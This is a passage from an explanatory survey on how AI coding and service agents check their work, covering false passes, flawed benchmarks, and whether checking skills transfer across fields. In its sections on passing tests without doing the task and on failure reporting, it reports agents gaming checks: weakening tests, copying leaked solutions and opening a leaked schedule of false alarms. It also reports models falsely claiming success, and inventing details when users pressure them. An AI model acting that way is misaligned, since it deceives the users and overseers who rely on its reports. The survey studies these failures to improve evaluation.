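If an agent can't undo an action, it is useful to check the action beforehand. Checking every action would be slow, but most actions only gather information. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied agents serving simulated airline and shop customers in τ-bench. Only 14% to 18% of the agents' steps changed anything, for example by cancelling a booking or issuing a refund.

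The researchers compared each run with a correct solution and counted how many more or fewer state-changing actions it contained. For three models, they estimated that one extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% in the shop tasks and 87% to 96% in the airline tasks. One extra or missing action of another kind cut the odds by 1% to 19%, and this effect was not statistically significant in three of the six cases.

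For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each mismatch in a state-changing action reduced the odds of success by 96%, and each mismatch in another action reduced them by 19%. If the agent had an 80% chance of success, one mismatch of the first kind would lower it to about 14%, and one of the second kind to about 76%. The difference is partly due to the benchmark grading the final state of the database, which an extra refund would make wrong but an extra search would not change.

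SABER adds a check before each state-changing action. A second model describes the action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. SABER also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and removes less relevant parts of the conversation. The table gives average success over three runs on a corrected version of τ-bench.

| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Shop, without SABER | Shop, with SABER |
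|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

In a separate test with Qwen3 on the airline tasks, reminders and confirmations each added about 10 points, and using both added about 20. On the shop tasks, using either one alone worked slightly better than using both.

The confirmations bring in outside evidence, because the user knows what they want. In these tests, another language model played the user and answered every request. Real people may approve requests without reading them properly, so they could catch fewer mistakes. On coding tasks, where no one was available to confirm anything, reminders raised Qwen3's success rate only from 42.6% to 45.1%.

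Checking actions before they run does not always help. Zhuang and colleagues also had a safety model review every proposed action and reject those it considered unsafe. GPT-5.4 then solved markedly fewer tasks than it did without review. Unlike SABER's check, this one covered all actions and was made without consulting anyone who knew what the task required.

Checking one action at a time can also miss a problem with a later step. An agent might cancel a flight with the customer's approval, then discover that no seats are left on the replacement. *Do Not Restart* (2026), a study of agents that take over unfinished work, warns that irreversible steps can leave a task stuck partway. Before the first such step, the agent should check that the later steps are still possible.

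## Checks that pass wrong work or reject correct work

An agent that repairs its work or rolls it back relies on a check to decide when to stop. The check can accept wrong work (a *false pass*) or reject correct work (a *false alarm*). How far the agent can trust a pass depends on how often the check makes each mistake and how often the agent's work is correct.

### How often accepted work is correct

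Suppose a test suite accepts every correct patch and 20% of wrong ones. If an agent writes 100 patches and half are correct, the suite accepts the 50 correct patches and 10 wrong ones, so 83% of accepted patches are correct. If only 5 of the 100 are correct, it accepts those 5 and 19 of the 95 wrong ones, so about 21% of accepted patches are correct.

In general, let *p* be the share of patches that are correct, *t* the share of correct patches that the check accepts, and *w* the share of wrong patches that it accepts. The share of accepted patches that are correct is

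tp / (tp + w(1 − p)).

An agent that keeps writing new patches until one passes cannot do better than this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for independent attempts at one task. If s = tp + w(1 − p) is the chance that a single patch passes, the chance of ending with a correct patch within *n* attempts is

(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The second factor approaches 1 as *n* grows, so success levels off at tp/s. The table shows the formula's results for the agent that is right 5% of the time.

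| Attempts allowed | Ends with a correct patch | Ends with a wrong patch | No patch passes | Correct patch, if the check were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% | 76% | 5% |
| 5 | 16% | 59% | 25% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 74% | 6% | 40% |
| 20 | 21% | 79% | under 1% | 64% |

The extra attempts mostly produce wrong patches that pass the suite. For 90% of this agent's accepted patches to be correct, the suite could accept at most about 0.6% of wrong patches.

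If a check never accepts wrong work, false alarms only slow the agent down, because the agent can try again until a correct patch passes. If the check accepts some wrong work, false alarms also lower the share of accepted patches that are correct. That share would fall from 21% to 12% if the suite rejected half of the correct patches and still accepted 20% of the wrong ones.

### Retrying until a test passes

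An agent's tasks usually vary in difficulty, and retrying concentrates false passes on the hard ones. Suppose half the tasks are easy (p = 50%), half are hard (p = 5%), and the test suite is the original one. Then 65% of the patches that pass on the first attempt are correct, but only 31% of those that first pass on the fifth attempt are, because by then the agent has finished most of the easy tasks.

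*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP. It used the benchmarks' original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more false passes. For many of them, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

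Stroebl and colleagues also counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false pass. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though making more attempts did not itself reduce the score. At that penalty, a passing program is worth submitting only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. False passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, so the penalty matters less for those models. The researchers could not identify the reason for this difference.

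Newer measurements are consistent with the results of Stroebl and colleagues. In mathematics, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds that solutions that needed more attempts to pass are more likely to be false passes. Iyengar reports that tests accept a larger share of the wrong programs that stronger models write, but stronger models also write fewer wrong programs, so a larger share of their accepted programs can still be correct. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 40% of its wrong programs, 96% of its accepted programs are correct. If a weaker model is right 30% of the time and the tests accept only 20% of its wrong programs, 68% of its accepted programs are correct.

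Agents rarely recover from a false pass. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing self-test in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B. Even when the agent had run the test file that the hidden tests belong to, 28% of its patches failed the hidden tests. With one common harness, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-test did so with a wrong patch, and only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one.

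### Tests that are too loose or too strict

The tests that researchers use to grade agents also pass wrong work and reject correct work. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-examined 11,041 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, all from the top 30 agents on its leaderboard. They had a language model write tests for untested code near each fix. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to reject those. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the agents' patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

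In one task, code in Django, a framework for building websites, had to give a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the correct patch converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed a new test that used a number as the password.

Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, because a stronger test can check for a detail that the task never required. The researchers tried to loosen such tests, but relied on models to judge which alternative patches were equivalent to the reference. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting both the share of correct patches that a check accepts and the share of wrong patches it rejects.

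OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found many false alarms in the same benchmark. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned, so any solution without a function of that name failed.
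- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task didn't describe. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% means that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, have serious flaws even if every unaudited task is sound. The rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed.

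OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Models seem worse than people at recognising loose tests. Human reviewers named loose tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for a process that relied mainly on AI agents.

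Models also rarely write tests that avoid both mistakes. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran model-written test suites against 82,579 patches from coding agents. The best system's tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch in 59.3% of tasks, but they also accepted the other correct patches and rejected the wrong ones in only 9.2% of tasks.

### What passing tests leave out

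A patch can pass its tests and still have a security hole. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent frameworks on 150 security-related Python tasks. In one task, the agent had to fix code that built a system command from a user's input, which would let an attacker add their own commands. Its patch limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but still ran the command in the same unsafe way. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless input.

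The researchers confirmed 170 such cases in 1,030 runs, or 16.5%. In nearly half, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In 30.6% it had introduced a new weakness, and in the rest its protection was inadequate. The rate is weak evidence about current agents, because every framework used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, and the tasks came from collections of vulnerable code. The study may also have missed some cases, since people reviewed only the patches that automated security checks had flagged.

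Project maintainers, who decide which changes enter the code, apply broader standards than tests do. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches by AI agents, without telling them who had written each patch. Nearly all of the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved 68% of those, so METR adjusted the agents' scores for this strictness.

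After the adjustment, about half of the agents' passing patches were still not good enough to merge. Across the five models, the approval rate was 24 percentage points lower than the test score. Some rejections concerned style or project conventions, but in others the patch didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The agents had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as human developers usually do, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

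METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a false alarm in only one task. OpenAI's audit found flaws at a far higher rate, but its reviewers checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's checked whether a particular rejected patch was good enough to merge.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, includes maintainers' standards in its grading. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and decided which faults would stop them from accepting a patch. A patch with any such fault scores zero, even if the fault is a design choice that doesn't affect behaviour. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a warning through a new logging function and the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users see the same warning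 either way, but the first line would be separated from the rest if someone later changed where the function sends its text.

Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds requirements that an agent has to infer, such as fixing the same bug everywhere it occurs. At its launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, compared with its 54.6% on the previous version. Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in the comparison, but its own model, SWE-2, scored 23.9%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers found faults in those changes.

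### Feedback that leads to the wrong repair

A misleading result can also cause new errors when an agent uses a check to guide repairs. For example, a compiler may report an error in a generated file. If the agent edits that file, the error disappears but returns when the next build regenerates the file. The agent should have changed the source used to generate it.

A *flaky* test sometimes fails on correct code, for example because it depends on timing. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 900 of them correct, and the test fails on every wrong change and, at random, on 5% of the correct ones. Of the 145 failures, 45, or 31%, are false alarms. If the agent reruns the test without changing anything, only about 2 of those 45 fail again, so false alarms make up about 2% of the repeated failures.

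If a test fails intermittently and an agent edits the code before rerunning it, the agent can't tell whether the test would have passed without the edit. The test will probably pass the second time even if the edit did nothing useful, and the agent will conclude that it fixed a bug. Rerunning the test on unchanged code can also mislead the agent, because some real faults, such as two processes writing to a file at once, appear only occasionally.

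A result can also be accurate but out of date, like the old failure report in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Or the tool may not have run the check at all. If an agent runs its tests from the wrong folder, some test programs find no tests and finish without an error, which is easy to mistake for a pass.

Jarmak separates whether a check ran properly on the intended version from whether its verdict is right. Better tests would not have helped with the old report or the wrong folder. For those cases, Jarmak recommends recording the version of the work, the version of the check and the environment with every verdict. This record covers more than Gao and colleagues' fingerprints, which include only the code and the tests.

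Evidence on whether agents question what a tool reports is indirect. When Cuadron and Gupta sent GPT-5.6 random false alarms, it almost always changed its correct code. The agents in *FeatureArc* dismissed most failures of their own tests as unrelated, usually without checking. Agents may therefore trust outside messages too much and their own tests too little, but the two studies differ in many other ways. A direct experiment would give an agent a faulty tool and record whether the agent tests it, for example by running it on an input with a known answer.

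### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also pass a check without doing the work it is meant to measure. It might write code that handles only the tested inputs, weaken the tests, or look up an existing solution. Lattner suspected the first of these in the C compiler because of its built-in header definitions. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because retrying and training both favour whatever passes. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained against imperfect checks may learn to exploit the checks' weaknesses.

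How often agents do this depends on what they can access. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, gives a second-hand figure that over half of the apparent successes on that benchmark may be retrieved answers. In some of Cuadron and Gupta's runs, GPT-5.6 likewise opened the leaked schedule of false alarms.

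A model may also reproduce a solution from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` setting that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from Django's release notes.

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from writing code for particular test inputs. Keeping the test files out of its reach and grading the work on a clean copy also prevent it from changing them. The agent can still find the original fix in the project's history, so whoever sets up the task must remove that too.

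Hidden tests become less independent each time the agent sees their results. With the suite from the start of this section, a wrong patch has a 20% chance of passing. If an agent submits five wrong patches and sees the result each time, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The final score should therefore come from tests that were not used during the repairs. If the same tests are used for both repair and scoring, as in Cuadron and Gupta's study, a false pass counts as a successful repair.

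Test writers can also look for weaknesses in their tests before an agent does. FrontierCode tries its checks on deliberately wrong or incomplete solutions, which they should reject, and then on an unusual but correct solution, which they should accept. It also requires the agent's own tests to fail on the original code.

False passes can show where new tests are needed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found 484 wrong patches that passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks. Models wrote short programs that exposed the faults, and the researchers kept a program as a new test only if the reference solution and the other acceptable patches passed it. The new tests rejected 264 of the 484 wrong patches, or 55%. The researchers could not add tests for 81 tasks, most often because the reference was the only correct patch, so they had no other with which to check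 whether a new test would reject correct work.

If the suite in the opening example improved by the same proportion, it would accept about 9% of wrong patches instead of 20%. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 83% to 92% for the agent that is right half the time, and from 21% to 37% for the agent that is right 5% of the time.

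## Whether recovery carries over to work without cheap checks

An agent that fixes a program can check the fix by running tests. Agents also book trips, analyse data and write reports, but for these tasks a person has to do much of the checking, or nobody does it.

### What makes a check cheap

An agent can use a check many times during a task if people agree on what counts as correct, a machine can apply that standard, the result arrives quickly, and a failure shows roughly where the fault is. Few tasks outside programming meet all four conditions.

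| Task | Agreed standard | Automatic execution | Time to a result | Location of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a program | Tests define the behaviour, where they exist | Yes | Seconds to minutes | Often a line or a named test |
| Booking travel | Dates and prices are clear, preferences often are not | The agent can reread the booking, but a trial purchase costs money | Seconds for a confirmation, weeks for a missed connection | Usually one wrong field |
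| Analysing data | Clear for arithmetic, disputed for the choice of method | The code runs, but nothing tests the conclusion | Seconds for a crash, months or never for a false conclusion | A line for a crash, any step for an odd result |
| Writing a research report | Clear for quotations and figures, not for coverage or emphasis | Only for links, quotations and sums | Hours or days for an expert's review | A sentence for a false statement, nowhere for an omission |
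| Giving strategic advice | Often none | No | Months or years | Unclear, since luck and execution also affect the outcome |

Most tasks involve both quick checks and checks that take much more work. Suppose an agent analysing sales joins two tables by customer name instead of customer number. Customers who share a name are credited with one another's purchases, the program runs without an error, and the average it calculates is wrong. Counting the rows before and after the join would expose this mistake in a second. But if the company's records cover only online sales, the agent can't find out what the shops sold by checking those records.

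The lack of an easy way to check the work also affects training. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, cites Wei's "verifier's rule", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. So if an agent is worse at writing reports than at fixing programs, the cause could be missing feedback during the work, weaker training beforehand, or a harder task. Comparing its scores on the two kinds of work can't separate these causes.

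### Three claims about transfer

People who expect recovery to spread beyond software may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- *The habit of checking transfers.* A model trained on code also looks for ways to test its work when it analyses data. Researchers could compare the model before and after training and count the useful checks it makes unprompted in the new field.
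- *The ability to find errors transfers.* The trained model also notices more of what is wrong. Testing this means planting known errors in the new kind of work, then counting how many the model finds and how much correct work it rejects.
- *Results hold up when the signal is removed.* The agent does nearly as well when nothing tells it whether it is right. Researchers would have to give the same agent the same tasks with and without feedback, and grade both sets of results in the same way.

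An agent that tests its work often may still be unable to tell whether the work is correct. The *FeatureArc* agents tested their work constantly, but passing their own tests was weak evidence that the work was correct.

### Habits of checking after training on code

The best evidence on habits comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen's *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026). They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding and command-line tasks. Hidden checks graded every attempt. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, so passing 3 of 12 earned 0.25, but breaking any protected behaviour reduced the reward to zero. The model never saw a reference solution, so it had to produce its own evidence that the work was right.

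The model's scores rose on all six outside benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. On DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing projects, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects take hours, it rose from 5% to 25%, though with only 20 tasks, that is an increase from one solved task to five. Two of the benchmarks used harnesses that were not part of the model's training.

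The researchers then compared runs on the same task before and after training. One task asked for a program to solve a two-dimensional equation and supplied no reference results. The original model treated the problem as effectively one-dimensional and tested its solver on data built from the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out the input that would produce it, and checked whether its solver recovered that solution. The check exposed an instability, which the model fixed before submitting.

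In another task, the model had to write a decompression program but had no reference tool to produce test files. The trained model also wrote a compressor, then checked that compressing and decompressing a file returned the original.

The training tasks included no equation solvers or compression programs, so the model must have learned to make more use of knowledge it already had. However, Mehta and colleagues concentrated on tasks that only the trained model solved, so their examples don't show how often it devises such checks. Every benchmark was also coding or command-line work with a precise specification. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

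Some evidence suggests transfer between fields. Mehta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by their group in which training on office work, with no programming, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. Recovery training on desktop workflows also improved results on the live web tasks in Odysseys. But SWE-Bench Pro uses tests for grading, so the office-work result shows a gain on checkable tasks. Whether training on checkable tasks improves work without cheap checks remains an open question.

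### Training on mathematics and code, tested elsewhere

Two studies address that question more directly, though they measure the quality of answers and not the ability to find errors.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 percentage points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on questions about law, medicine, finance and tables of facts. Individual results varied widely. Twelve of the 18 models lost accuracy outside their training fields, but eight also lost accuracy inside them.

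The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment, training one small model separately on 40,000 problems in mathematics, in code and in other subjects. None of the three models improved significantly outside its own field. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training with a different starting model, accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, though that figure included code problems.

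The poor transfer suggests that skills learned in mathematics and code are of limited use in subjects that need different knowledge and reasoning. It can't be due to a lack of automatic scoring, because the legal and medical questions in this study have known answers that a program could check.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested work that has no answer key. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on 5,000 prompts in several ways. For prompts with known answers, the reward could depend on whether the final answer was correct. For open-ended chat requests, the reward came from a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like a response. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are sets of open-ended requests, scored by how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

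| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, rewarded for correct answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many subjects, rewarded for correct answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| The same kind of questions, 46 times as many | 77.0% | 85.4% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| Chat requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

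Training on mathematics improved open-ended answers, but much less than training on chat requests did, and using far more questions with known answers did not increase the gain. Some of the gain may have come from learning to respond to requests at all, since the starting model had not been trained as an assistant. By contrast, training with the reward model improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training with checked answers did.

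Yin and colleagues used small models and single responses, so none of the models had to find and repair a mistake in a long piece of work. A judge's preference also doesn't show whether an answer contains an error.

### The same patches graded by tests and by people

Having a program and a person grade the same work keeps task difficulty constant. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this for 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge.

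Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke rules on formatting or types. METR estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of work on average, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task.

A linter can find some of these faults, such as bad formatting, in seconds, so the agent could have had that feedback. Judging documentation is harder to automate. The gap between the two grades therefore comes partly from checks that the agent failed to run and partly from standards that no simple program can apply.

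In METR's later study, about half of the passing patches met the maintainers' standard after adjustment. The tasks were much smaller than in the earlier study, with human-written solutions changing an average of 17 lines rather than more than 500. Maintainers' scores rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points and could easily have been chance. The change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, so some progress is in things that tests don't measure.

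These comparisons change the grader but not the agent's feedback, since the agents saw neither grade while they worked. They show how far a test score overstates the quality of finished work, but not how much worse an agent performs without feedback. Cuadron and Gupta isolated the effect of feedback by running agents on the same chains of coding requests with and without outside messages. A similar experiment on data analysis or research reports would need people to supply the messages and the grades.

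### Difficulty and missing feedback across fields

METR defines an agent's *time horizon* as the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks. For software, mathematics contests and science questions, the leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. For tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing at a similar rate.

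Screens give agents weaker feedback than tests do, but other causes probably matter more. METR notes that *OSWorld* attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, only 11.1% of the tasks a person could finish in under half an hour were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to the demands of reading the screen and operating the programs.

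The comparison also provides no evidence about fields where work is hard to score, because nearly all benchmark tasks are easy to score. METR warns that this makes performance on them easier to improve through training than performance on real work. Even in software, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, so performance on long tasks is poorly measured too.

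A 50% success rate is useful when results are easy to check, because the user can discard the failures and try again. Without an easy check, the user may not know which results to discard. In a note, METR (2026) says that some hard-to-verify tasks that require high reliability need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating. For example, if an undetected mistake costs 50 times as much as the agent saves on each task, unchecked work saves money only if the agent fails on fewer than one in 50 tasks.

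Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured errors in 52 professional fields when models received no feedback. They gave 19 models real documents to edit, then asked them to reverse each edit, which would restore the original if done perfectly. In one case, the model had to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one. After 20 such edits, the three leading models of early 2026 had lost an average of 25% of the content through a few severe, unreported errors.

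Python was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) preserved at least 98% of the files' content. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. The models had no tools in this experiment and could not run the code, so feedback during the work can't explain their success with Python. They may have benefited from training on large amounts of code, or Python files may be easier to edit accurately.

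Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models' final scores fell by an average of 6 percentage points. The harness was basic, and a better one might help. Still, running a program is of little use unless the agent finds something to compare the output with.

In these tasks, the agent could create such a comparison by merging the files again before delivering the accounts and checking the result against the original, much as Kimi tested its decompression program. This would reveal missing and altered entries, but not an expense in the wrong category, because merging would put that entry back in its original place. For the same reason, the study's scores may miss some mistakes in the first half of each edit.

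### A change across 189 files

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a large change to software that had no tests for the new behaviour. The program, an extension for the code editor VS Code, had about 718,000 lines of code. Closing a panel ended the AI request running in it, and Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue. When reopened, the panel had to show everything produced in the meantime, without repeating any of it.

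An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a specification and compared it with the existing code in 14 further sessions, making about 85 corrections. It then wrote the new code and fixed the errors that the compiler and unit tests reported. In 17 more sessions, it audited the code against the specification and made 116 corrections. No person reviewed the code or ran the program during this time. The whole change took three days and cost $2,430.

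The first seven audits led to 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7 and 8 corrections. The next eight led to 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 10. Abenhaïm stopped when two audits in a row found nothing. The counts may be uneven because later audits examined parts of the code that earlier ones had missed, or because some corrections introduced new faults. The counts don't show how many of the corrections were necessary.

Two empty audits are limited evidence that the work was finished. Suppose each audit has a probability *c* of finding any particular fault, independently of the other faults and audits. If *k* faults remain, the probability that two audits find none of them is

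(1 − c)²ᵏ.

With *c* = 0.3, all five remaining faults would escape both audits only 3% of the time, but a single fault would escape both 49% of the time. If the model cannot recognise a certain kind of fault, *c* is zero for that kind and no number of audits will find it. An audit that finds nothing can therefore be weak evidence that no faults remain. The specification's last audit also found nothing, when the specification listed 160 files to change, but the finished work changed 189.

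Better evidence came from running the program. Abenhaïm reports that the new behaviour worked the first time anyone tried it, that the project's older unit tests showed no regressions, and that about 30 later sessions revealed no bugs. If those sessions were typical and independent, that result is still compatible with a fault that appears in up to one session in ten. Some of the most likely faults in this change depend on exact timing, such as closing a panel just as new text arrives, and could appear much less often than that.

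The case shows that an agent can make a very large change without tests for the new behaviour, but not how often this succeeds or how much the audits contributed. Running the program after each audit would have shown whether it improved over time or had worked from the start. Abenhaïm's company makes the agent, and the paper acknowledges that the results are self-reported and not compared with another method.

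### Whether the agent reports a failure it has seen

When an agent's work takes a lot of effort to check, a user may have to rely mostly on the agent's own report. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested whether models report failures accurately when shown the evidence. Each of their 100 tasks gave the model a user's request and a tool result that made the request impossible to fulfil. The tool had failed to retrieve a page, open an attachment, run code or get permission, or it had returned outdated data.

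Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people graded the 3,600 responses.

| Instructions | False claim of success | Invented details | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also admit limits and claim nothing unobserved | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| State the status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

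Simply asking for honesty reduced false claims from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the four required fields, no model's rate exceeded 2%.

Most of the false claims came from tasks in which the user pressured the model. For the first three models tested, under the basic instructions, the rate of false claims was 85.0% when the user forced a choice between answers. The rate was also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure, but close to zero when the request was neutral. The requests also differed in content, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

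In these tasks the model had already received a clear error, so the results show whether it reports errors, not whether it detects them. A required evidence field can't reveal a mistake that the agent hasn't noticed. Zhu and colleagues also included no tasks in which the tools worked, so they couldn't tell whether the stricter format makes models deny real successes.

### Errors with traces and errors without

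The optimistic case is that an agent could check much of this work if it tried. It could count the rows after joining two tables, open every source a report cites, or reverse an edit and compare the result with the original. Models often know such methods but don't use them. Mehta and colleagues concluded that their training had mainly taught the model how to finish work, not new technical knowledge, and 1,700 tasks were enough to make a difference. If these habits carry over to other fields, agents could create many of the verification signals their tasks lack. Training also doesn't have to depend on exact answers, since Yin and colleagues' reward model improved open-ended answers as well as mathematics.

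A sceptic can accept all of this and still point to errors that leave no trace. Let W stand for whether the work is correct and O for everything the agent could observe at a reasonable cost. If the observations would look the same whether the work was right or wrong, then

I(W; O) = 0,

and no amount of skill or diligence will reveal the error. The records that contain only online sales are one example, if nothing the agent can reach mentions the shops. A strategic recommendation may be another, because the evidence that it was wrong does not exist until years later. Training has the same limitation. Mehta and colleagues' hidden checks rewarded the model for avoiding errors that those checks could detect, and errors that nobody detects can't serve as examples to learn from.

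The disagreement is therefore largely about what share of errors in a given kind of work leave evidence that an agent could find. That share is probably high for calculations, bookings and quotations, lower for the choice of a statistical method or the omission of a source, and lowest for strategic advice. Current evidence supports the optimists on technical work with clear requirements, where trained models have begun to build their own checks. The question is still open for research reports and advice.

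An experiment could test whether checking skills transfer from code by planting errors in data analyses and reports. Some errors would be detectable with a further check, and others would be undetectable from the available evidence. The same model would review the work without feedback, before and after training on code. If the skills transfer, the trained model should find more of the detectable errors without rejecting more correct work, but do no better than before on the undetectable ones.

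## Substitutes for a cheap check: judges, rubrics, proofs, repeated work and people

An agent that issues a refund or summarises a contract can't run a test suite on the result. Its developers need another way to check it, and only some of the alternatives provide new evidence.

| Substitute | What goes in | What comes out | New evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge that reads the transcript | The task and the record of the run | A verdict, often with a confidence | None | It believes a confident account of work that never happened |
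| Model judge that can query the environment | The same, plus read access | A verdict based on what it looks up | The present state of the database or files | It looks up the wrong thing |
| Rubric | The work and a list of criteria | A score for each criterion | None by itself | Something important is not on the list |
| Process check | A log of tool calls | A flag for missing steps | What the agent actually did | The agent takes the right steps with the wrong material |
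| Proof checker | A formal statement and its proof | Acceptance, or an error at a particular line | Whether each step follows | The statement doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Repeated work | Several attempts at the same step | The answer that wins the vote | None about the world | Most attempts share the same error |
| Human review | The work and anything the reviewer looks up | A verdict with reasons | Knowledge of what the work is for | It is slow and expensive, and reviewers miss things |

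### Judges that only read

A second model can read the record of a run and judge whether the agent finished the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well such judges detect *false success*, in which an agent claims to have completed a task it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it has refunded $686 when the database contains no refund.

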